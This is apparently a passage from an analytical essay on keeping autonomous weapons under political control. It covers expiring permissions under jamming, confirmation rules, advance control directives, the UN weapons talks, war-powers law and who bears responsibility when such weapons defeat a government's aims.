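A government can also require a weapon to get confirmation before it attacks politically sensitive targets. This addresses omission, and also staleness if the person who answers knows what has changed. A could have required confirmation for B's flagship, for a ship that had turned back, or for the first attack after release. The last rule is probably the most useful, because nobody has to guess in advance which ships will matter. If the frigate was the first ship to cross the line, the boats would have needed confirmation before attacking it.

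The question has to reach somebody who knows about the talks, and that person may be several levels above the commander. Deveraux warns against keeping release authority that high. He argues that if only the defence secretary or a theatre commander could release these weapons, they would become strategic rather than tactical tools, and units would rarely get to use them. He would vary the level by theatre and weapon, so that a division might control systems that operate deep in enemy territory while a brigade or battalion controlled less contentious ones. This is sensible for ordinary attacks, and a government could combine it with a short list of questions that go to the capital whichever unit controls the weapon.

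### When nobody answers

A boat that sends a query and gets no reply needs a default action. It can continue its mission, hold its fire and stay in place, return home, or destroy itself.

In the 1950s, the US Strategic Air Command used a procedure known as "fail safe" for its nuclear bombers. On warning of an attack, the bombers could take off towards the Soviet Union, but their crews had to turn back at a set point unless they received a coded order to go on. A bomber would therefore turn back if its radio failed or an enemy blocked the order, whereas a bomber that depended on a recall order would continue its attack.

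The same idea would make the boats' permission to attack expire unless someone renewed it. Suppose headquarters sends one message an hour, and each message that arrives lets a boat attack for the next *n* hours. If jamming blocks a share *j* of the messages, each independently of the others, the boat has permission for

1 − *j*^*n*

of the time. The table compares this with the chance that the cabinet has changed its mind since the last message, using the same invented rate as before.

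| Permission lasts | Chance that the cabinet has changed its mind by expiry | Share of time with permission, half of messages blocked | Share of time with permission, nine in ten blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1% | 50% | 10% |
| 3 hours | 4% | 88% | 27% |
| 12 hours | 15% | Nearly 100% | 72% |
| 24 hours | 28% | Nearly 100% | 92% |
| 72 hours | 63% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

Under light jamming, a permission that lasts a few hours leaves few boats unable to attack and keeps them fairly up to date. Under heavy jamming, A has to choose between short permissions, which often leave boats unable to attack, and long ones, which may leave boats acting on an old decision. Real jamming also tends to come in long stretches. A complete blackout that outlasts the permission disarms every boat, so B could open the line by jamming it for a night.

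The central trade-off is that autonomy is most useful where jamming cuts communication, which is also where leaders can't recall a weapon. When the link is good, a human operator can usually make the decision, so there is less need for autonomy. For any one target, a government has to choose between a weapon that stops when it loses contact and one that keeps working under jamming.

The boats' default when they lose contact also changes B's incentive to jam them. B has good reason to jam them if they would stop, but could lose a frigate if they would carry on. A could announce that they will carry on, hoping that B would leave the link alone, but the officers who ran B's jammers did not know that their own leader needed the link to work.

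Directive 3000.09 has a rule for weapons that can't complete their mission within their limits. Deveraux reads it as requiring such a weapon to return to base or destroy itself if it can't get guidance from an operator, and as forbidding it to adopt a new mission under some broader intent. He considers this an extra burden on units with poor communications. The rule would not have stopped the boats, because they were within their limits.

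### Deveraux's four principles

Deveraux thinks the debate about autonomous weapons pays too much attention to the last moments of an attack. In his view humans always control these weapons, because they design them, give them missions, and decide when and where to use them. He therefore wants the Pentagon to spell out what has to happen before release, under four headings:

1. Certification: the people who plan or launch these missions train on the weapons and earn a formal qualification, partly through graded simulations.
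2. Authority: written policy says which commander may release which weapon. If qualified staff have planned a lawful attack, their planning counts as the "appropriate" human judgment that the directive demands.
3. Restrictions: staff work through a checklist that includes flight paths, areas of attack, and how long a weapon may operate without human contact. They narrow the permitted targets further for each phase of the operation.
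4. Accountability: units report and investigate failures, and the Pentagon might collect the reports in a database, much as it does for aviation safety.

The restrictions matter most for political control. A limit on time without contact works much like the expiring permission in the table, if the weapon stops when the time runs out. Deveraux also suggests that the Pentagon could restrict autonomous weapons where "an unintended engagement could have strategic implications". That wording should probably cover intended engagements as well, since the boats sank their intended target. Nothing under the four headings requires qualified staff to know their government's current aims. A's theatre command could have met all four and still released the boats for three days.

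One of Deveraux's scenarios is an aerial minefield, a swarm that loiters over a strip of ground and attacks armoured vehicles that enter it. The commander could switch it off for a while to let friendly or neutral traffic through, which is hard to do with buried mines and is what the frigate needed. But Deveraux adds that distance or degraded communications would justify letting the swarm run without an operator, and degraded communications may also prevent the commander from switching it off. In another scenario, an operator with a tablet supervises a protective swarm over a unit on the ground, but may stop supervising if the unit comes under attack. These missions are thought experiments, and some assume technology that doesn't exist yet.

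### Drones without a link in Ukraine

Two reports from Ukraine in 2026 suggest that some forces are choosing weapons that keep working over weapons they can call back, though neither report is conclusive.

The June reports concerned drones that reportedly attacked after losing their link. This is credible because tracking software can already follow a vehicle that a pilot has picked out, and a jammer near the target often cuts the link in the last part of the flight. This also makes the reports hard to check, because an observer who sees a jammed drone hit a lorry can't tell whether the software chose the lorry or a pilot had marked it before losing the picture.

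The July report was about a Russian drone found without an antenna. A recovered drone is better evidence than a claim about behaviour, but the missing antenna shows only that nobody was steering it by radio. It might have been flying to a fixed point, matching the ground against a stored picture of its target, or trailing a cable. A single drone also doesn't show how common the design is.

Anews notes that public information doesn't always show how far humans were involved in a particular attack. *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report published by WFTV, cites activists who say drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few conflicts but not widely.

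Who chose the target matters less for recall, because a drone that has lost its link, or never had one, can't receive new orders either way. Small attack drones usually fly for less than an hour, so few political decisions will become outdated during the flight, but the same design would be far more dangerous in a boat that waits for three days.

### Deciding in advance

Advance control directives are meant for weapons that will be out of contact. Kate Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, proposed them because people can't usefully supervise a machine that acts in milliseconds or one that does nothing for weeks. A commander would instead rehearse the mission with lawyers, engineers and people who know the operation. Simulations would slow down fast events and speed up slow ones so the team could judge each decision at a human pace.

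The resulting directive would describe the weapon, the conditions it may operate in, the missions and actions it may carry out, the commander's goals and tolerance for risk, and who is responsible for what. When out of contact, the machine would compare its situation with the scenarios in the directive, choose among the actions authorised for those scenarios, and keep a record for later review.

This could catch many omissions, because a team that works through a hundred imagined encounters will probably think of a ship that turns back, but it may not keep the directives from going out of date. Devitt acknowledges that the medical directives she takes as her model have often failed to affect important outcomes, because a patient's condition changes quickly and few conversations are detailed enough to cover what happens. She hopes for better results with machines because people can restrict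 them to a few functions and because a machine can't change its mind, but that inability was the whole problem off the island.

The comparison with medicine fails in another way. A patient's directive takes effect because the patient can no longer decide, and a relative or doctor then interprets it. A's head of government could still decide, but she couldn't reach the boats, and no one was on board to interpret a directive. Devitt adds that commanders who receive only part of the relevant information can't take full moral responsibility for a directive. A cabinet that keeps its talks secret would put its commanders in that position.

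Each British prime minister already writes similar instructions, in handwritten letters that tell the commanders of the country's nuclear-armed submarines what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. The letters, which no commander has ever had to act on, come directly from the prime minister, so no headquarters can remove the reasons for the instructions along the way.

### What armed forces have tried

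Experience with these measures is uneven, and most of it comes from weapons with a human nearby or with very little time to act.

| Measure | Failure it mainly addresses | Experience so far |
|---|---|---|
| Short missions, narrow areas | Staleness, omission | Decades of use in torpedoes and homing munitions |
| Cap on attacks | Aggregation | Automatic for a munition with one warhead; a shared cap for a group is harder |
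| Recall or redirection | Staleness | In service on some missiles and loitering munitions, given a working link |
| Permission that expires without renewal | Staleness | Cold War bombers, with crews on board |
| Confirmation for chosen targets | Omission, staleness | Common for crewed forces and piloted drones |
| Forced pause | Flash escalation, aggregation | Stock exchanges; a proposal for weapons |
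| Advance control directive | Omission | A proposal |

Demonstrating that a missile accepts a new target tests only part of political control, because the demonstration starts when an operator enters the command. A full test would have to start when political leaders make a decision that only a few people know about, and measure how long that decision takes to change what the weapon does while someone jams the link.

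### Agreements between rivals

Some failures need two governments to fix them. A can slow its own swarm over the strait, but it can't slow B's.

By the 1960s American and Soviet warships were harassing each other so often that accidents were routine. In May 1967 the destroyer USS Walker collided with Soviet ships on two successive days. In 1972 the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which required captains to keep clear of each other, banned mock attacks such as aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships, and set up yearly meetings where naval officers could review complaints. Because the agreement did not limit the number or type of ships, each navy could check the other's compliance by watching its ships.

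In a 2021 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an Autonomous Incidents Agreement on this model, in which states would agree on how their autonomous systems should behave when they meet. The report also discussed marking systems to show how autonomous they are and keeping them out of certain areas. Such rules could help with both flash escalation and misread signals. If A and B had agreed to keep their swarms ten kilometres apart, a flash of sunlight on a wing would have been much less likely to look like an attack.

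A light that means "a human is in control" is harder to verify than distance, since the owner can switch it on whether or not it is true. An agreement of this kind also works mainly in peacetime. It might have prevented the exchange over the strait, but B would not have expected A's boats to keep their distance during a blockade. The Soviet and American navies kept to their agreement reasonably well because both had crews they wanted to protect, and that motive is weaker with uncrewed vessels. Horowitz and Scharre's version remains a proposal.

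The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. It is not binding, and nearly sixty states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, though China and Russia had not. Endorsing states pledge, among other things, to build safeguards into military AI so that they can detect unintended consequences and disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. This amounts to a promise of recall, but the declaration sets no standard for how recall should work under jamming. Recall also depends on somebody recognising the behaviour as unintended, and A's boats were behaving as their designers had intended.

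The newest measure is a channel between Washington and Beijing for AI incidents. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the United States announced it on 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, along with what it called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". No crisis has tested the channel, and it is uncertain whether either side would use it for a weapon that had just fired. Older communication lines have a discouraging record. In February 2023, for example, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

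A channel of this sort would not let a government reach its own weapons, but a leader who can't recall a weapon can still warn the people it may attack. A and B's leaders could already talk, and the frigate sank anyway. If A's head of government had known about the jamming, she could have told B's leader when the boats' mission would end and asked him either to hold the frigate back until then or to have his fleet stop jamming for an hour. Revealing the limits of its own blockade is a considerable sacrifice for a government at war, but it may be worth it if the government wants the talks more than the blockade.

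### The UN talks

The main international negotiations concern a different problem. They take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. The expert group's December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), still lists several of the measures above. Under the draft, states should limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of attacks that a weapon may carry out by itself. They should ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can destroy, disable or neutralise itself. The weapon should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention.

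The draft doesn't mention escalation. It ties the limits to compliance with international law, "in particular" humanitarian law, and to protecting civilians. A weapon that attacks only warships in an empty stretch of sea would easily meet most of these requirements. The same limits could also serve political control, but a state that set them only to protect civilians would have little reason to make them strict at sea, where there are few civilians.

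The group adopted its final report by consensus in September 2026. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia and the United States insisted on late changes that narrowed the scope from all international law to humanitarian law and removed a reference to ethical considerations. The narrower scope leaves out the UN Charter's rules on when states may use force against each other, which are closer to the question of widening a war. An unofficial transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* shows that when the group's chair presented the report to the states, he summarised it as covering a definition of the weapons, humanitarian law, human control and judgment, the reduction of risks, and accountability, and did not mention escalation. Workshops alongside the September session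 also focused on humanitarian law, using realistic combat scenarios with questions about it, according to the programme published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

The convention exists to limit suffering in war, so the diplomats didn't overlook this. Addressing Altmann and Sauer's worries about stability between states would take a different forum or a broader mandate.

The report also leaves open how much contact operators must keep with the weapon. Before the group adopted it, Türkiye said it understood the references to control and human judgment not to require constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use, according to another United Nations transcript. Washington had also sought flexibility on human judgment, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. On Türkiye's reading, the text could therefore allow a weapon that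 nobody can reach for three days.

On 21 November 2026 the convention's review conference gave the expert group two more years. Anews reports that the group is to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed starting formal negotiations. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference chose a weaker verb. Austria had warned in September that another mandate for discussion alone would not resolve the remaining disputes.

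The mandate also leaves open which weapons the instrument will prohibit and which it will regulate. Support for binding rules is broad. In October, 163 states backed a General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations. But Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and the convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block the result in 2028.

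## Whose political reasons should count, and who answers when they are defeated?

In the example of the frigate off the island, A's head of government wanted restraint and the boats undermined it, but political leaders can also want to escalate. In 1999, when a few days of bombing did not make Yugoslavia withdraw from Kosovo, NATO governments widened their target list to include power stations and ministries in Belgrade. A weapon that kept to the first week's limits would also have failed to track their reasons.

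A leader's political aim may be to stay in power. Argentina's military rulers invaded the Falkland Islands in April 1982, during an economic crisis and days after large protests against them, and historians commonly think they hoped a victory would keep them in power. Leaders also disagree with each other. In 1999 Pakistani troops crossed into the Indian-held part of Kashmir near Kargil. The prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, later said the army had kept the full plan from him, while the army chief, Pervez Musharraf, said he had briefed him. Even if an autonomous weapon at Kargil had fully served the army's purpose, people would still disagree about whether it had served the government's.

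Suppose A's head of government refuses B's request because she thinks sinking the frigate will win her the next election. The link works, and the boats sink the frigate on her order. The boats have followed the reasons of the person at the top of the chain, but it is less clear that they are under meaningful human control.

### Motives and good reasons

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow that a system serving bad political goals could still be under meaningful human control, since they regard such control as necessary for a system to serve good goals but not as a guarantee that it will. This fits how people usually assign blame. We hold a dictator responsible for what his army does because he controls it.

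Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, argues that their theory commits them to a stricter view. He distinguishes normative reasons, which are facts that count in favour of an act, from motivating reasons, which are the beliefs and desires that lead someone to do it. Someone who takes an umbrella on a day that stays dry has a motivating reason but no normative one. A person can be wrong about the facts, as when a leader attacks because she mistakes an exercise for an invasion. A person can also be wrong about what the facts count in favour of, as when a leader sinks the frigate for votes, knowing that it has come to help end the war.

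Veluwenkamp goes back to the theory of free will that the tracking condition came from, which is supposed to explain why, for example, a drug addict lacks control. The addict responds very well to her motives, since she wants the drug, believes that taking it will satisfy her, and takes it, but she fails to respond to the facts that count in favour of stopping. If responding to motives were enough, she would be in control. So the theory has to be about normative reasons, and an account of human control over machines that relies on it should be too.

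He keeps the scale of proximal and distal reasons, but points out that both motives and normative reasons occur all along it. A reason is not good just because a president has it. The two views give different answers when a leader orders an attack she shouldn't.

| Case | If control means tracking the leader's motives | If control means tracking normative reasons |
|---|---|---|
| She orders the sinking to win votes, and the boats obey | Tracking condition met | Not met |
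| She orders it because she wrongly believes the frigate is about to shell a port, and the boats obey | Met, unless the weapon's own sensors misled her | Not met |
| She orders it to win votes, but the boats hold fire because of a limit that the legislature set | Not met | Met, if the limit makes the boats respond to what really counts |

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could dispute the first row. Their definition requires a system to track the relevant *moral* reasons, and winning an election is hardly a moral reason to sink a ship. But they say a weapon tracks the relevant reasons of a commander who knowingly uses it for an unlawful attack, so it would be odd to exclude a politician because her aims are bad.

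Veluwenkamp's point about the addict is convincing, but it is hard to apply to weapon design. Engineers can program in only the reasons somebody believes count, not the ones that really do. If they programmed in their own views about when a war is worth widening, the boats would track the engineers' reasons. If the boats were designed to work out which reasons count, they could act against everyone's orders. However, an officer who refuses an illegal order, or a legislature that forbids attacks on the mainland, is also part of the system and can make it respond to good reasons without any boat having to recognise them.

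The second half of Veluwenkamp's argument concerns responsibility. He sets out three premises:

1. An account of meaningful human control should identify who is responsible when a system causes harm.
2. Tracking plays an important part in this, because the people whose reasons a system tracks are the ones in control of it.
3. If all reasons are agent-neutral, tracking cannot play that part.

A reason is agent-neutral if it applies to everyone in the same circumstances. Classical utilitarians think all moral reasons are agent-neutral. If keeping the war limited matters because it saves lives, the operator and the designer have that reason as much as the head of government does, so finding that the boats respond to it doesn't tell us whose control they are under. If it matters because the head of government promised her parliament she would keep the war limited, the reason is hers in particular.

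One could reply that some reasons belong to particular people, or go back to tracking motives, which always belong to someone. Veluwenkamp prefers to drop the second premise and determine responsibility by the tracing condition alone. This gives a sensible result for the leader who wants votes. Her boats don't track the reasons that count, so they are not under meaningful human control in his sense, but she is still responsible because she understood what they would do and ordered it anyway.

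### Who may start or widen a war

People disagree about which reasons for war are good, so constitutions settle who decides. An early draft of the American constitution gave Congress the power to "make" war, but the 1787 convention changed the word to "declare" so that the president could still repel sudden attacks. In Germany, parliament must approve armed missions abroad, though in an emergency it can do so afterwards. The British government can go to war without a parliamentary vote, although it has often asked for one since the Iraq war.

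Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argues in "Delegating War Initiation to Machines" (2024) that a state that automates its defence against sudden attacks may be handing a machine the decision to start a war. In an interview, UVA Law's *Using Artificial Intelligence in Warfare Creates Constitutional Concerns, Argues Professor*, she compares this with earlier delegations to people. President Dwight Eisenhower authorised seven military officials to launch nuclear weapons, and more recent presidents have let the armed forces carry out offensive cyber operations without asking first. A state could similarly let its computers respond to an attack on its military bases by triggering code it had already hidden in the attacker's systems, causing physical damage. Deeks wants governments to check whether their own law allows such a delegation, and she urges Congress to legislate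 for strong oversight.

Her longer article on delegations to people, *(Sub)Delegating National Security Powers*, lists their costs. Delegation can blur who is politically accountable, and the person who receives the power may not act as the president intended. Lower-ranking officials are also generally less sensitive to the full range of foreign policy concerns at a given moment, a problem the boats off the island had in an extreme form.

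In the exchange over the strait, A's coastal battery fired at B's after 15 seconds. If A's cabinet had ruled out attacks on B's mainland, nobody with the authority to change that policy had done so by then. A defender of the system could say that the cabinet did decide, because it approved the rule that the battery applied. That argument is good when the rule leaves little to judge, such as an order to shoot down any missile heading for a ship, but much weaker when the rule permits strikes on the other side's territory if an attack is "imminent". The president's authority to act without Congress depends on whether there is an attack to repel. Under such a rule, the software decides whether there is one, and its decision can widen the war.

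Approving a rule also means accepting the risk of mistakes. Suppose A keeps 200 armed drones in the air all year, which is about 1.75 million flying hours, and a drone wrongly detects an attack once every ten million flying hours on average. The chance of at least one false alarm that year is then about 16 per cent. A legislature could reasonably accept or reject that risk, but only if it knew the number.

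Existing laws on war powers were written for slower wars. Under the American War Powers Resolution of 1973, a president who sends forces into hostilities must report to Congress within 48 hours, and must generally stop after 60 days unless Congress approves. An exchange between swarms would be over long before either deadline. The law might not even apply to such an exchange. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that its air campaign in Libya did not count as "hostilities", partly because American forces were in little danger. The Trump administration made a similar argument in late 2025 about its strikes on boats it accused of carrying drugs. By that reasoning, a president who used only uncrewed weapons might never need Congress's approval.

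The sociologist Jenny Davis goes further than Deeks and proposes prohibiting automated decisions to resort to force. Her proposal appears in a brief for Erskine's *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* (2025), a set of recommendations to the Australian government. She wants people with real expertise, such as senior officers and intelligence specialists, to make these decisions, rather than technicians who mainly understand the software. This would rule out the coastal battery's automatic reply. The ban would probably need an exception for a gun that only shoots down incoming missiles, since there may be no time to ask anyone.

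Delegation to people also raises concerns. *The Insidious War Powers Status Quo*, an essay in the Yale Law Journal, criticises the way officials in the American executive branch have already spread powers to use force by delegating them further down. Deeks found that Congress, and sometimes even the president, did not know about every existing delegation. A delegation to software could be easier to check in one respect, because a parliamentary committee can read a boundary or a cap on attacks but can't see what a general is thinking. The committee could not learn much, however, by inspecting a neural network that classifies flashes of light.

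Governments also have reason to keep the slow process where time allows. Deeks and her colleague Kristen Eichensehr, quoted in the Miller Center's *Ashley Deeks News Feed*, warn that without checks between parties, branches of government and agencies, groupthink can lead governments to start or escalate conflicts. A cabinet that approves an automatic response in peacetime can debate it in advance, but it has to debate an imagined crisis.

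### Limits on the war as a whole

The UN Charter forbids states from using force against each other, except in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authorisation. Customary law adds that self-defence must be necessary and proportionate. Force is necessary only if the state has no reasonable peaceful way to stop the attack. It is proportionate only if the whole response is no more than the state needs to defend itself. A campaign can be disproportionate as a whole even if every attack in it passes the separate proportionality test for civilian harm.

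In April 1988 the American frigate Samuel B. Roberts hit a mine in the Persian Gulf. Nobody died and the ship did not sink. The United States blamed Iran, and four days later it destroyed two Iranian oil platforms and sank or damaged several Iranian warships. In its 2003 judgment, the International Court of Justice said it could not consider the attack on the platforms in isolation from the rest of the operation, and it found both the attack and the operation as a whole disproportionate.

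This reasoning applies to the eight warships that A's boats sank one by one. If A was defending itself, each ship was probably a lawful target, but the total may have exceeded what A needed. Some lawyers think a state defending itself in a full-scale war may fight on to victory, while others think necessity and proportionality limit it throughout. On the stricter view, an offer by B to leave the island could also make further attacks unnecessary, even though the ships themselves would be unchanged. A's government would then have a legal duty, as well as a political reason, to count the sinkings and tell its boats about the talks.

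Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, discusses a related idea from just war theory, the philosophical tradition about when war is morally permissible. The idea is that a government considering force short of war, such as a single air strike, should take into account how likely it is to escalate. This comes close to making escalation control a moral requirement. In Erskine's report, Renic recommends keeping some slack in decisions on force, because people need spare time to respond to something new.

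Mistakes are a separate legal problem. On a strict reading of the Charter, A used force unlawfully when its drones fired at a flash of sunlight, whatever A believed. Deeks, in her brief for the same report, thinks such an AI error would probably be unlawful unless the mistake was honest and objectively reasonable, or some other legal excuse applied. She recommends that allies test how their systems interact, including as adversaries. If Altmann and Sauer are right that nobody can test two hostile swarms together before a real confrontation, A may find it hard to show that releasing its own swarm was reasonable.

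Even if A is liable, this is the responsibility of a state, and it leaves open which people should answer for the decision.

### Who understood both the boats and the talks?

Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, wants responsibility to stay with the humans who decide when and how to use force. He adds that leaders can also be at fault for refusing AI that could reasonably have reduced civilian harm. Erskine says that political and military leaders, the executive and the legislature remain responsible for decisions to go to war, even if they take advice from a machine. These are good principles, but several people may have decided when and how to use force without any one of them knowing enough to meet the tracing condition. The relevant knowledge was probably divided among several people in the case off the island.

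| Person | What they knew about the boats | What they knew about the politics |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | That the boats keep their last orders when jammed | Almost nothing |
| Operator | Their settings and the state of the link | What the news reported |
| Commander | That he might lose contact during the three days | The purpose of the blockade, and perhaps that one ship was to pass |
| Head of government | That A had armed boats at the line | The offer, and how much she wanted the talks |

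Nobody in the table has both kinds of knowledge, but for the tracing condition Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also accept a person who was *in a position* to understand. When the cabinet approved the blockade, the head of government could not have known about B's offer, but she could have foreseen that she might change her mind and asked whether anyone could reach the boats if she did. If she had the opportunity and didn't ask, part of the responsibility traces back to her failure to ask, as the drunk driver's traces back to drinking at the bar.

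The minister can't fairly be expected to think of every technical question. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think designers have a duty not to make it unduly difficult for users to check a system. For a minister, that might mean a sentence in the cabinet papers saying that jamming could make the boats impossible to recall for three days. Anyone who left that sentence out, or assured her that recall was reliable, bears more of the responsibility. Zena Assaad and Elizabeth Williams, writing in Erskine's report about systems that advise on the use of force, recommend that states document the roles of people and machines. The same record would help here, especially if it named the person who had to tell the cabinet about the limits of recall.

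### Can anyone make a leader answer?

Political leaders can sometimes be convicted under the doctrine of command responsibility, which holds superiors criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by people under their control. After the Second World War, the Tokyo tribunal convicted Koki Hirota, a former foreign minister, partly because he had not pressed the Japanese cabinet to stop the atrocities in Nanjing. The statute of the International Criminal Court still covers civilian superiors, but only if they knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them, whereas a military commander can be liable for crimes he should have known about.

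None of this applies to the frigate, because sinking an enemy warship is not a crime, and a boat is not a subordinate who can commit one. The court can also try leaders for aggression if they plan or start a war that manifestly violates the Charter. That charge might cover a leader who invades a neighbour to win an election, but it would be hard to apply to one who needlessly sinks one more ship in a lawful war, even though the sinking might prolong the war by a year.

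Oversight outside the courts can be broader. Ilse Verdiesen, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Virginia Dignum proposed a framework for it in "Accountability and Control Over Autonomous Weapon Systems" (2021). They define accountability as an obligation to explain one's conduct to a forum, such as a court or a parliament, and they combine three kinds of control:

- technical control, which covers the machine and its inputs and outputs
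- socio-technical control, which covers how people work with it
- governance, which covers the institutions that supervise those people

The framework applies before, during and after a weapon's use. It can extend to a minister through governance, if a parliament has the power to question her. To cover political reasons, the parliament would also have to ask what the government was trying to achieve that week and whether anyone had told the people running the weapons, which an inquiry into civilian deaths would not ask. It could ask about recall before release and about the result afterwards, but supervising a three-day mission while it is under way would be much harder.

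Accountability can fail even after an ordinary air strike. In June 2015 a Dutch aircraft bombed an Islamic State bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, and the explosion killed about 70 civilians. The defence minister wrongly told parliament that the Netherlands had caused no civilian casualties. Journalists revealed the truth in 2019, after she had left office. It took that long even though there was a pilot, an allied investigation and a destroyed neighbourhood that reporters could visit.

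A minister can also resign without proof that she understood the weapon. Lord Carrington, Britain's foreign secretary, resigned three days after Argentina invaded the Falklands, although he had not wanted or expected the invasion. A minister can take political responsibility in this way even when knowledge is so scattered that nobody meets the tracing condition. But parliaments and voters can only react to what they find out, and A's government would have an incentive to announce that its boats had sunk an enemy frigate without mentioning the talks.
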